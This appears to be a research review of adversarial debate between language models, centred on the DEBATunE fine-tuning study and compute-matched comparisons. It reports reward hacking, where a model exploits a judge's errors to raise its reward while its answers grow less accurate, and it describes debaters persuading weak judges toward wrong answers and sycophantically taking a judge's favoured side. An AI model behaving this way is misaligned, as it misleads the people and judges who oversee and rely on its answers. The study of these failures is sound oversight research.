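# Adversarial Debate Between Language Models as a Source of Better Arguments and Training Data

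## What the method is and what it is compared with

In adversarial debate between language models, two models, or two copies of one model, argue opposite sides of a question over several turns. A language model is a program, like the ones behind ChatGPT, that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The two sides need not agree at the end. Researchers use debate to get better arguments or answers from existing models and to produce material for training further models. The idea of training on debates goes back to a 2018 proposal for keeping AI systems honest by having them argue in front of a human judge. Results since then are mixed, partly because several procedures share the name and the experiments measure different things.

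### One question, argued twice

Moniri, Hassani and Dobriban (2024), in *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models via Debates*, ranked models by having them debate twenty-five questions, such as whether to ban bottled water. They assigned each model a side and instructed it to "zealously support it" and refute the points the other side had raised. An invented debate under such instructions might go like this.

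The debater for the ban opens by saying that the bottles fill landfills, that the water costs many times what tap water costs, and that most buyers have a safe tap at home. The opponent attacks the last point. Taps fail after floods and when old pipes leak lead, and a ban would empty the shelves just when people need them. Besides, a thirsty traveller who cannot buy water will buy a soft drink in the same plastic. The first debater replies that a law can exempt emergencies, admits that the point about soft drinks has force, and proposes public refill fountains to meet it. It then rereads the exchange and writes a final statement:

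> Cities with safe tap water should ban the sale of bottled water because it creates unnecessary waste. They should suspend the ban during floods and contamination warnings. They should start it only once stations and parks have refill fountains, because otherwise travellers will switch to soft drinks in the same plastic.

The same model, asked once to argue for the ban with no opponent, might write:

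> Governments should ban bottled water. It creates plastic waste, takes energy to transport and costs far more than tap water. However, it remains important for people without clean water, so a balanced approach may be best.

The statement written after the debate answers the objections a reader would raise and keeps to its position throughout, while the text written without a debate drifts from its position in the last sentence. But the debate took four model calls instead of one, and each later call included the earlier speeches. The difference may come from the opponent or from the extra computation.

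### Three procedures with one name

*Can LLMs Speak For Diverse People?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses debates much like the one above to generate training text, in a pipeline called DEBATunE. After the debate, one debater reads the full transcript and writes a final statement, and no judge decides who won.

In other debates, a judge reads the transcript and gives a verdict. The judge is a person or a model, usually weaker than the debaters. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) uses multiple-choice questions about short stories. One debater defends the right answer, the other defends the most tempting wrong one, and the judge can read only the parts of the story that they quote. In one transcript, the question is why a family is travelling together. One debater quotes a character's plan to build a community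 as proof that the trip is missionary work, the other quotes the grandfather on the hundred million dollars he made, and each accuses the other of misreading. The judge then picks a winner and states a confidence between 50% and 100%.

Judged debates can also have unequal roles, where a proposer offers a solution and a critic assesses or attacks it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tests a version in which the critic may agree with the proposer, so both can win or both can lose.

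The order of speaking can affect which side the judge favours. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, let debaters speak in sequence and found that the judge favoured whoever spoke second in five of six pairings of models. Arnesen and colleagues avoid this by having both sides speak at once, each seeing only the other's earlier speeches. Moniri and colleagues run every topic twice, reversing the order the second time.

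Consensus debate has no assigned sides. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) follows the protocol that Du and colleagues introduced in 2023. Several models answer independently, then each reads the others' answers and keeps or revises its own. After a few rounds, a majority vote decides the final answer. This method suits questions with one right answer, but it has no obvious way to produce a strong case for a position most of the models reject.

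| Procedure | How it ends | What it yields for training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opposed sides, no judge | One debater writes a final statement | The final statement, or the whole transcript |
| Opposed sides before a judge | The judge gives a verdict | The transcript, a preference between two speeches, or a reward |
| Consensus debate | Majority vote | The agreed answer and the reasoning behind it |

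### How a debate becomes training

Supervised fine-tuning is further training of a model to reproduce example responses. The developer pairs a request, such as "argue for a ban on bottled water", with the final statement from a debate, then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make that statement a more probable reply. If this works, the model learns to write in one call what previously took four. To train a better debater, developers can use whole transcripts. Arnesen and colleagues began by fine-tuning a model on transcripts of human debaters and of GPT-4.

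Preference training uses pairs of responses, one better than the other. The common method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises this quantity, averaged over many pairs:

log σ( β [ log( π(w) / π₀(w) ) − log( π(l) / π₀(l) ) ] )

Here π(w) and π(l) are the probabilities that the model in training assigns to the better and the worse response, and π₀ is the same model frozen before this training began. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training raises the probability of the better response, relative to the frozen copy, by more than that of the worse one, and β controls how close the model stays to that copy. Arnesen and colleagues obtain their pairs by sampling two speeches for the same side at the same point in a debate, continuing the debate to the end from each, and comparing the judge's confidence in that side.

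Reinforcement learning trains a model without giving it examples to copy. The model writes something, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat what earned a high reward. When another model acts as judge, its verdict determines the reward. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) sample the judge eight times on each debate over a mathematics problem. If six of the eight votes back the proposer, the proposer receives 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25, so whatever one side gains, the other loses. The danger is reward hacking, in which a model increases its reward by exploiting the judge's errors instead of doing the task better. When Kenton and colleagues trained a model without a critic, its reward kept rising while its answers became less accurate.

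Self-play means training or testing a model against a copy of itself. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, a single model plays both proposer and critic under different instructions and learns from both roles. Best-of-N draws N responses and keeps the one a judge scores highest. It changes no parameters, but it can stand in for training towards that judge and takes less compute.

### The single-model comparisons

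Debate often beats the easiest baseline, a single answer from one model. Across 23 small open models, Ferreira and colleagues found that consensus debate gained between 3.3 and 6.6 percentage points over a single answer on the three automatically scored tasks that left room for improvement. This is little evidence that the exchange itself helped, since almost any extra work on the answer might have done the same.

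A more demanding baseline is self-revision, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own draft without an opponent. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) cites several studies in which self-correction or one long chain of reasoning matched or beat debate at an equal budget.

Debate can also be compared with a single model that has the same total token budget for one answer. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) makes this comparison on questions that require chaining several facts. With 100 thinking tokens, too few for useful reasoning, debate averaged 37.0% correct and the single model 29.0%. With 500, the single model was slightly ahead, 39.0% to 38.0%, and at larger budgets it stayed at or near the top. Tran and Kiela explain this with a theorem that a message between models cannot contain more information about the answer than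 the sender's full context, because the message is computed from that context. The theorem assumes a reader that uses its whole context perfectly. Real models do not, especially when the context is long or noisy, and Tran and Kiela expect debate and similar schemes to become competitive in those cases.

The comparison for judged debate is consultancy, in which a single model argues to the judge with no opponent. Arnesen and colleagues tested three versions of consultancy.

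- In single consultancy the model argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time. The judge was right in 68% of cases.
- Ensembled consultancy averages the judge's verdicts on two separate consultants, one for each answer (72%).
- Double consultancy puts both consultants' speeches in front of the judge together, though neither consultant has seen the other's (75%).

Debate reached 77%, nine points above single consultancy. Seven of those points appeared even when neither side answered the other, so most of the benefit in this experiment probably came from hearing both cases, not from rebuttal.

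Elasky and colleagues point to a different weakness in the baseline. Forcing a consultant to defend an answer it would not endorse makes consultancy artificially weak, which makes debate look better by comparison. They instead use open consultancy, where the proposer argues for the answer it produced.

When debate is used to produce training data, it should also be compared with training data produced without debate. Li and colleagues fine-tuned one model on statements from debates and another on statements that the same generator wrote about the same topics without debating. This separates the effect of debating from the effect of the topics, but not from the effect of the additional model calls.

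### Why the computation has to match

A debate among K models over T rounds takes about K × T calls, so comparing it with a single call can be misleading. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) shows this with results that Choi and colleagues published in 2025. Over fourteen combinations of model and benchmark, a single run averaged 67.0% and a debate among five models averaged 71.5%. A majority vote over the debaters' five opening answers averaged 74.7%, higher than the debate itself.

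Calls are not the only cost. *PACE* lists six resources that an experimenter can match or fail to match: thinking tokens, total tokens, money, elapsed time, the number of independent samples, and calls to outside tools. Reading is expensive in a debate. If each model rereads only the others' latest messages, the debate uses as many tokens as

K·T + (T − 1)·K·(K − 1)·r

independent answers, where r is the share of a single answer's tokens that the model writes rather than reads. Three models over three rounds, with r at one half, cost as much as fifteen answers, not nine.

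No experiment can equalise all six, so Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proposes a one-directional rule. If a baseline ties or beats debate while using no more of the declared resources than the debate did, the exchange added nothing. If debate wins, the win counts only if the baseline used at least as much as the debate. By this rule, Ferreira and colleagues' result is quite damaging to consensus debate. Their debate between three models over three rounds used 3.4 times as many tokens as a vote over nine independent answers, but it only tied with the vote on three tasks and lost by 2.3 points on a fourth.

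One exception is *MADIAVE* (2025), which applied debate to inferring product attributes that a listing does not state. With ten calls each, debate reached 87.91% and a majority vote 86.69%, while a single answer reached 85.68%. But debate's calls contain more text, so a majority vote given the same number of tokens might close the 1.2-point gap.

All of these tests score answers as right or wrong, and most concern consensus debate. They apply imperfectly to the bottled-water case because you can't take a majority vote over essays. For free text, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recommends a different control, in which one model writes several independent drafts and a final call reads them all and composes the result. This control gets the same total number of tokens as the debate.

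### Five outcomes

Even a fair comparison needs a definition of "better", and experiments on debate use at least five.

- Argument quality is how good the text is by stated criteria. Li and colleagues had GPT-4 rate helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail. They also call their statements more "salient", a loose word for how clearly and prominently a statement makes the points that matter for its side, but they give salience no score of its own.
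- Stance adherence is whether a text argues only for the side it was told to take. Li and colleagues call it controversy controllability. GPT-4, without knowing the assigned side, estimates what share of the text supports each position.
- Persuasiveness is how often a debater wins the judge's verdict, whichever side it defends. Moniri and colleagues warn that a weak judge may reward debaters for seeming factual rather than being so.
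- Judge accuracy is how often the verdict is correct.
- Proposer accuracy is how often the proposer's own solution is correct. After training, this is the accuracy of the trained model.

Judge accuracy can fall even when argument quality, stance adherence and persuasiveness are all high, as an invented example shows. The number 2,047 is not prime, since it equals 23 × 89, and a small model acting as judge answers "not prime" when asked without any debate. A debater assigned the side "prime" then points out that 2,047 is one less than a power of two, a form that has produced many famous primes, and shows in order that 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19 all fail to divide it. All of this is true. The opponent objects that the list stops too early but names no divisor, and the judge changes its verdict to "prime". The winning speech was clear, well evidenced and faithful to its assigned side, but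 it moved the judge from the right answer to the wrong one.

Proposer accuracy has not changed yet. If asked to solve the problem itself, the winning debater might still answer "not prime", though training that rewards it for wins like this one may change that. A better opponent would have named the factors 23 and 89, leaving the judge one multiplication to check.

Published experiments also show that a model can do well on one measure and poorly on another. Li and colleagues found that Alpaca 7B, an early instruction-following model, kept to its assigned side in 91% of cases but lost 157 of 160 quality comparisons against their own model, mostly because it repeated the argument in the request and added little. Carro and colleagues found that models won more often when defending positions they already favoured, yet a second judge rated their arguments for the opposite position as clearer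 and more relevant. The two judges were different models, so some of that contrast may come from differences between them.

The gap between judge accuracy and proposer accuracy matters most for training. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael, a co-author of the experiment on short stories, said that debate had so far made supervisors more accurate, whereas the goal is to train more accurate models. One obstacle he named is that when both candidate answers are wrong, it is unclear which verdict would push the model in the right direction.

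## DEBATunE, where two opposed models write the fine-tuning data

DEBATunE's questions have no right answer, so the difficulty with two wrong answers does not arise. Two copies of GPT-3.5 argue about a controversial topic, one of them writes a final statement for its side, and a smaller model learns to write such statements on request. Li and colleagues published the results in August 2024. The models they trained, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, are weak by today's standards, but theirs is still one of the few studies to compare training data written with and without a debate.

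Li and colleagues wanted a model that would argue for whatever view its user held, including unpopular ones. On the test topic "Organ donation should be mandatory", Vicuna 7B, an open chat model, argued in favor when asked to. When a user asked it to argue against the topic on religious grounds, it kept explaining why organ donation is good and ignored the religious concern. Li and colleagues' model argued firmly for either side. Some chat models did much worse than Vicuna. LLaMA2 Chat 7B, which Meta had trained heavily for safety, kept to its assigned side in only 31% of cases because it tended to refuse or look for a safe middle ground.

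### The topics and their seed arguments

Li and colleagues started with about 200 topics from existing datasets and collected roughly a thousand more on subjects such as ethics, technology and health. They removed near-duplicates by hand and reworded the remaining 710 so that a person could plainly agree or disagree with each. They wanted every topic to have two defensible sides, which many older collections do not offer. One, for example, includes the statement "It is wrong to destroy someone else's property".

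GPT-3.5 wrote five one-sentence seed arguments for each side of each topic, which gives 710 × 2 × 5 = 7,100 seeds. For example, one seed for the position that AI ethics needs more regulation is "Ensuring AI systems prioritize human well-being and safety." A debate can expand each seed into a full statement. The team kept 80 topics for testing and trained on the other 630. The training data for their default model uses three of the five seeds per side, which gives 630 × 2 × 3 = 3,780 examples.

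They called this the largest open dataset of debate topics at the time, a claim about the number of topics rather than the amount of text. In the same year, Roush, Shabazz and colleagues (2024) released *OpenDebateEvidence*, a collection of 3.5 million documents from American school and college debating, all written or gathered by people.

### From a debate to one statement

Each seed gets its own debate. A system prompt tells both copies of GPT-3.5 that they are in a debate and must keep to their sides. The first copy writes a statement supporting the seed. The second looks for a logical flaw in it, asks questions and offers evidence against it. In the next round the first copy answers the questions, improves its statement and questions the opponent in turn. After m rounds the first copy writes a final statement s, which it draws from

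p_G( s | t, stance, a, s₁,₁, s₂,₁, …, s₁,ₘ, s₂,ₘ )

Here p_G is the probability that GPT-3.5 assigns to a text, t is the topic, a is the seed argument, and s₁,₁ to s₂,ₘ are the speeches of the two copies. The default is two rounds, so each final statement takes five calls, four for the speeches and one for the statement.

In an invented debate on mandatory organ donation, the assigned side is negative and the seed argument is that some faiths require burial of the whole body. The first copy expands on this, and the second replies that the law could exempt believers. The first answers that an exemption would make people declare their religion to a state office, and that someone would have to decide which beliefs are sincere. The second suggests that a signature should be enough. The first copy can draw on this exchange in its final statement by opening with burial, addressing the exemption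 before a reader thinks of it, and adding that a scheme anyone can leave with a signature is not mandatory.

The smaller model never sees this exchange. Its parameters θ change so as to maximise

Σₜ Σᵢ [ log p_θ( s⁺ₜ,ᵢ | t, +, a⁺ₜ,ᵢ ) + log p_θ( s⁻ₜ,ᵢ | t, −, a⁻ₜ,ᵢ ) ]

The sums run over the 630 topics and the three seeds per side, with a plus sign for the side that agrees with the topic and a minus sign for the side that disagrees. Only the topic, the side and the seed appear to the right of each bar. The training example for the invented run therefore pairs a request to oppose mandatory donation on grounds of burial with the final statement. The model has to learn to answer the point about exemptions even though that point isn't in its prompt.

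Training on the final statement therefore teaches a model to anticipate objections, whereas training on whole transcripts teaches it to take turns in a debate. An experiment with consensus debate gives some idea of the difference. *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) compares models trained with and without their peers' answers in the prompt. Including those answers raised accuracy in the last round of debate in seven of eight cases, but raised the accuracy of the first answer, which each model gives alone, in only five.

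The training itself was light. Three passes over 3,780 examples in batches of 128 come to about 89 updates of the parameters.

### How GPT-4 scored the results

For argument quality, GPT-4 rated two models' answers to the same request from 1 to 10. It did this twice, with the answers in both orders, and Li and colleagues then recorded a win, a tie or a loss. There were 160 comparisons, as many as there are sides in the 80 test topics. The win score is

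(wins − losses) / comparisons + 1

It runs from 0 to 2, and a model that is level with its rival scores 1.

Li and colleagues measure stance adherence by having GPT-4 estimate what percentage of each response's text is on the assigned side. They treat anything below 100% as a failure to keep strictly to the request. The score is the share of the 480 responses (80 topics, two sides, three seeds) that pass.

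This test can penalise good arguments. The invented statement on bottled water in the previous section includes an exception to the ban during floods. The exception makes the statement more convincing, but a strict reader might count it for the other side. A model that merely repeats its seed, as Alpaca mostly did, would not be penalised in this way.

### What the debate added

Li and colleagues tested what debate contributes by training LLaMA2 7B several times on the same topics, changing only how GPT-3.5 wrote the statements. GPT-3.5 answered each request directly for one version and debated for one, two or three rounds first for the others. They compared the quality of every version with that of Vicuna 7B, which is built on the same base model but was trained on conversations that ChatGPT users had shared.

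| Training data | Wins, ties, losses against Vicuna | Win score | Adherence, positive side | Adherence, negative side | Adherence, overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared conversations (Vicuna itself) | – | 1.00 | 0.900 | 0.796 | 0.848 |
| Topics without debate | 118, 27, 15 | 1.64 | 0.946 | 0.813 | 0.879 |
| One round | 134, 19, 7 | 1.79 | 0.954 | 0.950 | 0.952 |
| Two rounds | 135, 19, 6 | 1.81 | 0.958 | 0.979 | 0.969 |
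| Three rounds | 135, 17, 8 | 1.79 | 0.967 | 0.963 | 0.965 |

The model trained on data written without debate won 118 comparisons and lost 15, so its win score is (118 − 15)/160 + 1 = 1.64. With two rounds of debate, the model won 135 and lost 6, for a score of (135 − 6)/160 + 1 = 1.81. Training without debate therefore produced 103 net wins over Vicuna, and debate added another 26. About 80% of the improvement came from training on the task, which is not surprising because Vicuna had never been trained to write a statement for a given topic, side and seed, while the other models were fine-tuned almost entirely on that.

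The 80% may still understate the debate's effect. A model with 103 net wins out of 160 can gain at most 57 more, and debate added 26, nearly half. Li and colleagues compared the model trained on debates and the model trained without them only with Vicuna. Comparing the two directly would have avoided this ceiling.

Stance adherence shows almost the opposite pattern. Converted into counts, training without debate raised the negative side's passes only from 191 to 195 out of 240, while training on two rounds of debate raised them to 235. On the positive side, debate raised passes only from 227 to 230. The model therefore failed 43 fewer times after learning from debates than after training without them, and 40 of those were cases where it had to disagree with the topic.

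The first round accounted for 33 of the 40. Two rounds and three differed by only two responses out of 480, far too few to show that two is the best number. Ferreira and colleagues found something similar in consensus debate, where average accuracy rose from 84.6% before the first exchange to 87.2% after it, then stayed flat through five rounds.

The number of seeds mattered more than the number of rounds beyond the first. With one seed per side, or with all five, adherence was 0.933 instead of the 0.969 reached with three, a drop of 17 responses. Both less and more data lowered adherence, which is odd, but part of the drop is probably chance because each figure seems to come from a single training run. Li and colleagues also chose three seeds and two rounds by looking at results on the 80 test topics, so 0.969 is likely a little too high. The increase from 0.879 to 0.952 with one round is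 too large to explain this way.

### Why the negative side gained

Eight of the nine existing chat models that Li and colleagues tested kept to the negative side less often than to the positive one. Zephyr 7B Beta, for example, scored 0.942 when told to agree and 0.733 when told to disagree. GPT-3.5 may well have had the same weakness. If its direct answers drifted towards agreement, a model trained on them would drift too, which would explain why training without debate barely changed how often the model kept to the negative side.

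Li and colleagues think debate corrects the drift in two ways. If a debater strays from its side, its opponent can exploit the mistake, and the debater has to repair its statement in the next round. Each debater also has to consider and answer opposing arguments, and the researchers expect the smaller model to imitate this.

The debaters' system prompt, rather than the exchange with an opponent, may explain part of the gain. It told them they were in a debate and must keep to their side, whereas the direct answers may have come from a plain request. An extra condition in which GPT-3.5 gets the debate instructions but writes alone would separate the two effects, and it would have been cheap to run.

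### The human check

Li and colleagues also asked people to judge whether responses kept to their side. The judges rated 87 of 100 responses from the model trained on debates as good, 11 as bad and 2 as unclear. For Vicuna, the figures were 40, 53 and 7.

These figures show a much wider gap than GPT-4 had found, but the samples were not random. Failures were rare, so Li and colleagues included every response that GPT-4 had marked as bad and filled the rest of each sample with responses that had passed. GPT-4 had failed 15 of the 480 responses from their own model and 73 of the 480 from Vicuna, which left about 85 and 27 passing responses in the two samples. If people had agreed with GPT-4 every time, the result would have been 85 against 27, so most of the difference between 87 and 40 came from how the samples were chosen.

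The check is more useful as a test of GPT-4. The human readers also looked at 100 responses that GPT-4 had passed and found almost all of them good. Assuming that all the bad responses were among those GPT-4 had flagged, people confirmed 11 of 15 for the DEBATunE model and 53 of 73 for Vicuna, or 73% for each. GPT-4 was somewhat too strict, and equally so with both models. Corrected for this, the failure rates over all 480 responses are about 2% for the DEBATunE model and 11% for Vicuna, so the advantage over Vicuna remains.

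But the human readers saw no output from the model trained without debate, so the only evidence for the effect of debate, as opposed to the effect of the topics, comes from GPT-4's evaluations.

### Results on general benchmarks

Li and colleagues further trained two finished chat models, Vicuna 7B and WizardLM 7B, on the debate data alone to test whether statements from debates improve a model more broadly. WizardLM's average scores improved on all four evaluations, while Vicuna's were mixed, although Li and colleagues described the improvement as consistent.

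On AlpacaEval, where an automatic judge compares a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model, Vicuna's score rose from 73.1% to 78.8%. In a direct comparison on 218 general instructions, the further-trained Vicuna won 99, tied 76 and lost 43 against the original. Its average on four standard knowledge and reasoning tests fell from 57.95 to 57.77, and its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation over several turns, rose from 6.07 to 6.13. With one seed per side instead of three, the average rose to 58.47 and the MT-Bench score fell to 5.90.

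So the clear gains are on tests where a judge chooses between free-text answers. There is little sign of new knowledge, as expected with only 630 topics. The most important comparison is missing, because neither chat model was also trained on the same topics without debate. The AlpacaEval gain could therefore come from training on any detailed writing by GPT-3.5.

### "Higher-quality and more salient"

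Li and colleagues report that debates "generate higher-quality and more salient statements for each" side. Their evidence for quality is indirect, because GPT-4 compared the trained models' outputs, not the training statements. They never define salience and don't ask GPT-4 about it in either of their prompts. They use "salient" alongside "detailed", "stronger" and "high-quality" as if it meant much the same.

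Other papers are no more exact about what "salient" means. Betz's *syncIALO*, a program that generates artificial debates as argument trees, has a model write twice as many arguments as needed and keep the "most salient ones". There the word roughly means "most worth including", which describes the point itself rather than how a text presents it. Studies that rate whole essays mostly don't use the term. For example, the rubric in *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) covers persuasiveness, novelty and logical coherence.

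Salience, as this reference uses the term, would not be hard to test. Some readers could list the strongest points for a side in advance, and others could say which of those points they remember after reading each statement once. A debate might do badly on this test because the final statement has to deal with whatever the opponent raised. In the organ donation example, the exemption could easily crowd out the religious objection that the user cares about.

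A statement from a two-round debate takes five calls and a direct answer takes one, so the 26 additional net wins may reflect the benefit of working longer on a text. A control with five calls would test this. GPT-3.5 could draft a statement, then criticise and rewrite it twice. Alternatively, a fifth call could merge four independent drafts. The extra calls are a less plausible explanation for the gain in adherence, but a self-critic told to remove every concession might achieve it too.

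The evidence is mixed. *RedDebate* (2025) reports that self-critique produced more errors than debate, even with the same output-token budget. However, that experiment measured whether models respond safely to harmful requests, and disagreement between models may be more useful for spotting harm than for writing a good case against organ donation. In *Stance Drift*, Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026) asked models to compare their draft with the assigned stance and revise it where the two did not match. This helped GPT-4o-mini little, which suggests that a weak model does not easily notice its own drift. But their scale has five degrees of agreement, and most of the difficulty lies in the moderate ones, which DEBATunE does not include.

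GPT-4 rated answers partly on their level of detail, and a model given four debate speeches will probably write a more detailed answer than one given none. Li and colleagues do not report how long the statements were. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four model judges preferred the longer summary in about 74% of the pairs they decided, although the average difference in length was only 13 or 14 words. The longer summaries may also have been better.

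*Judging the Judges* (2026) distinguishes between length that adds content and length that does not. Three of its five judges favoured longer text regardless of quality, Claude slightly favoured shorter answers, and GPT-4o was close to neutral. The DEBATunE experiment used the earlier GPT-4, so the GPT-4o result is only mildly reassuring. Length bias would inflate the quality scores but has no obvious way to inflate adherence, so the gain on the negative side is the more reliable of the two findings.

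GPT-3.5 wrote the seed arguments, including those for the 80 test topics, as well as both sides of the debates, the final statements and the control's direct answers. The results show that the trained model can handle new topics, but only when requests are phrased the way GPT-3.5 phrases them. The dataset's version of what a religious opponent of organ donation would want to say is also GPT-3.5's prediction. *Argument Collapse* (2026), a study of model-written essays on contested public questions, concludes that models flatten the debate.

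Two copies of one model may also challenge each other too little. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had recent models discuss opinion questions and told them in some turns to be hostile and stress-test the other's position. In two-member debates between copies of the same model, 71.3% of the hostile replies still reported leaning towards agreement and only 12.0% towards disagreement. When the two models came from different developers, 43.7% leaned towards disagreement. Unlike Qian, DEBATunE assigns the models opposite sides, which surely produces more open conflict. But it does not give the opponent any objection that the first copy could not have produced itself. Li and colleagues name the choice of debaters as their main limitation, since they tried only GPT-3.5 and do not know whether weaker models could fill the role.

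### A later test with self-revision

Nobody seems to have repeated the training experiment with matched computation. Most later papers use debate to write better essays rather than to train models. *Debate-to-Write* (Hu, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives several models different personas and has them debate the plan of an essay, which led to more diverse and more persuasive arguments in both automatic and human evaluation. *Plan Dynamically, Express Rhetorically* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues) also builds essay plans through debate.

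In August 2026, *ARGUS* (Hu, 2026) compared debate with self-revision. The paper proposes a writing system that first models its audience's beliefs, and tests it against four simpler methods. These include self-revision, direct writing, and a method very close to how DEBATunE produces statements, in which two agents argue opposite sides and a single further pass writes the argument. GPT-5.4 judged the results in pairs, and Hu converted its verdicts into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Each method starts at 1500, and a 200-point lead means winning about three comparisons in four.

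| Model | Method | ChangeMyView | ExplaGraphs | iDebate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Debate | 1479 | 1214 | 1422 |
| | Self-revision | 1507 | 1539 | 1365 |
| | Direct | 1396 | 1451 | 1370 |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | Debate | 1441 | 1231 | 1228 |
| | Self-revision | 1516 | 1448 | 1495 |
| | Direct | 1323 | 1464 | 1417 |
| GPT-5-mini | Debate | 1557 | 1501 | 1491 |
| | Self-revision | 1483 | 1513 | 1491 |
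| | Direct | 1290 | 1285 | 1205 |

Debate beat direct writing in six of the nine cases, which is consistent with DEBATunE. But self-revision beat debate in six cases, lost in two and tied in one. On this evidence, a model that criticises its own draft usually does as well as one with an opponent.

Results differed widely between models, which the averages don't show. With GPT-5-mini, debate scored more than 200 points above direct writing on all three datasets and about the same as self-revision. With Qwen3.5-Flash, debate scored below direct writing on two of the three. A second test showed the same split. In it, GPT-5.4 played a sceptical reader and rated from 1 to 10 how far each argument had changed its mind. With GPT-5-mini, debate averaged 7.55, direct writing 7.35 and self-revision 7.26. With Qwen, debate averaged 4.45 and the other two methods each averaged about 5.7. Hu suggests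 that unconstrained debate can produce coherent arguments that don't address what the audience cares about.

This is weaker evidence against debate than it appears from the table. Hu used only 30 inputs from each dataset and does not say whether the methods had equal numbers of calls. Debate was also a simplified baseline in a test of a rival system, so there was little reason to tune it. Neither test measures salience or stance adherence, and a method that writes slightly worse essays might still produce better training data if those essays never waver from their stance. A high rating from a model also doesn't necessarily mean that an argument is sound. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) found that models ranked highest when people judged persuasiveness but did much worse under formal rules of argument, and that the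 gap was wider for systems of several agents.

### Other routes to a firm stance

Li and colleagues thought that statements by people would make better training data than statements by models, and suggested collecting them from debating websites. *SAD* (2026) uses argumentative dialogues from a web forum, with each reply labeled by its strategy, and reports that training on them substantially improved the debating of open models. Forum users have their own biases, but they at least hold the views they defend. *R-Debater*, by Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), instead leaves the model's parameters unchanged. An agent builds each speech from evidence and earlier moves retrieved from a store of past debates, and 20 experienced human debaters confirmed that the speeches were consistent.

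Newer models may not need this fine-tuning for the task that DEBATunE set. Liu and colleagues had nine models write arguments from a given stance on 112 debate topics, then had each model identify the stance from its own text. GPT-5.4 recovered the assigned stance 99.6% of the time when told to agree strongly and 98.2% when told to disagree strongly. For GPT-3.5 the figures were 62.1% and 52.7%, though a text labeled "agree" rather than "strongly agree" counted as a miss. Some open models still do worse when they have to disagree. Llama 4 Maverick recovered strong agreement in 85.7% of cases and strong disagreement in 51.5%.

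The difficulty now lies with moderate opinions. GPT-5.4 recovered plain "agree" in only 14.7% of cases and plain "disagree" in 13.6%. One of the main patterns across the models was turning a mild opinion into a strong one. Someone who has doubts about mandatory organ donation but is open to persuasion will struggle to get a text that says so. Training on debates is unlikely to help, because DEBATunE has only two sides and counts every concession as a failure.

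## How an assigned side changes the quality of an argument

DEBATunE's debaters argued both sides of every topic, including the side GPT-3.5 would not have taken if asked for its view. Carro and colleagues measured which side their models preferred before the debates began. The models won more often when arguing that side but got better ratings when arguing the other. The judge also seems to have preferred certain sides, which helps reconcile these two results.

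### How to tell which side a model favours

Carro and colleagues began with 300 questions that have no official answer. Most were moral scenarios, and 50 were contentious opinion questions, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. They asked o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each question five times, required a clear stance in at most 50 words, and took each model's most frequent answer as its "prior belief". They then reworded the questions and dropped any on which at least one model changed its answer, which left 145.

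The models rarely wavered. Carro and colleagues measured this with the entropy of repeated answers,

− Σ p log p

where p is the share of answers that take one side, take the other, or refuse to choose. It is 0 for a model that always answers the same way and about 1.10 for one that spreads its answers evenly. The four averages lay between 0.011 and 0.021.

A belief here means only a stable answer, and many of the remaining questions have answers that few people would dispute. In one scenario, a judge is offered a large sum to let a guilty defendant go. Another is about whether a personal trainer should claim certifications they do not have.

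Before some of the debates, one model read a description of the judge and then chose which side to defend. Carro and colleagues wrote these descriptions by hand so that the judge's views would clash with the model's own answer. For a model that put duty above retribution, for example, they described a vindictive judge who favored vigilante justice. The real judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, had no persona and was told to stay objective.

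When the prompt described the judge's persona, the models often switched to the side that persona would favor. Without a persona, they rarely left their own answer. The difference was statistically significant in both debate and consultancy (p < 0.0001). Claude and Gemini switched more often in consultancy, and the two OpenAI models switched more often in debate. Carro and colleagues call this sycophancy, but the prompt told the models that their goal was to convince the judge, so picking the judge's side was also a sensible way to win.

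### Two formats and two kinds of score

Each debater made three speeches of about 200 words. In simultaneous debates, neither side saw the other's speech until the round was over. In sequential debates, the second debater read the first debater's speech before replying. Every pair of models debated every question twice in each format, for a total of 1,740 debates per format.

In simultaneous debates, the two models swapped sides for the second debate, and the judge read each transcript twice, once with the speeches in each order, which gave 24 verdicts per question. In sequential debates, the opening model chose its side and the other model had to take the remaining one. In the second debate, the other model opened and chose. The replies would not have made sense with the speeches swapped, so these debates gave only 12 verdicts per question.

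Carro and colleagues converted the verdicts from the simultaneous debates into Elo ratings centred on zero. o3 scored 110.7, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 12.9, GPT-4o scored −35.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored −88.3. They then recalculated the ratings with each model treated as two competitors, one defending the model's own answer and one opposing it. All four models rated higher when they defended their own answer. For o3, the gap was substantial in simultaneous debates but fairly small in sequential ones.

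GPT-5-chat judged argument quality by comparing two arguments by the same model on the same question, one for that model's own answer and one against it, without being told which was which. One pair from each of three rounds, for 145 questions and four models, makes 1,740 comparisons per criterion. GPT-5-chat chose the argument against the model's own answer more often on relevance, clarity and use of evidence (p < 0.0001 for each). With so many comparisons, a 55% to 45% split is enough to reach that level, so the p-values are weak evidence of how large the difference was.

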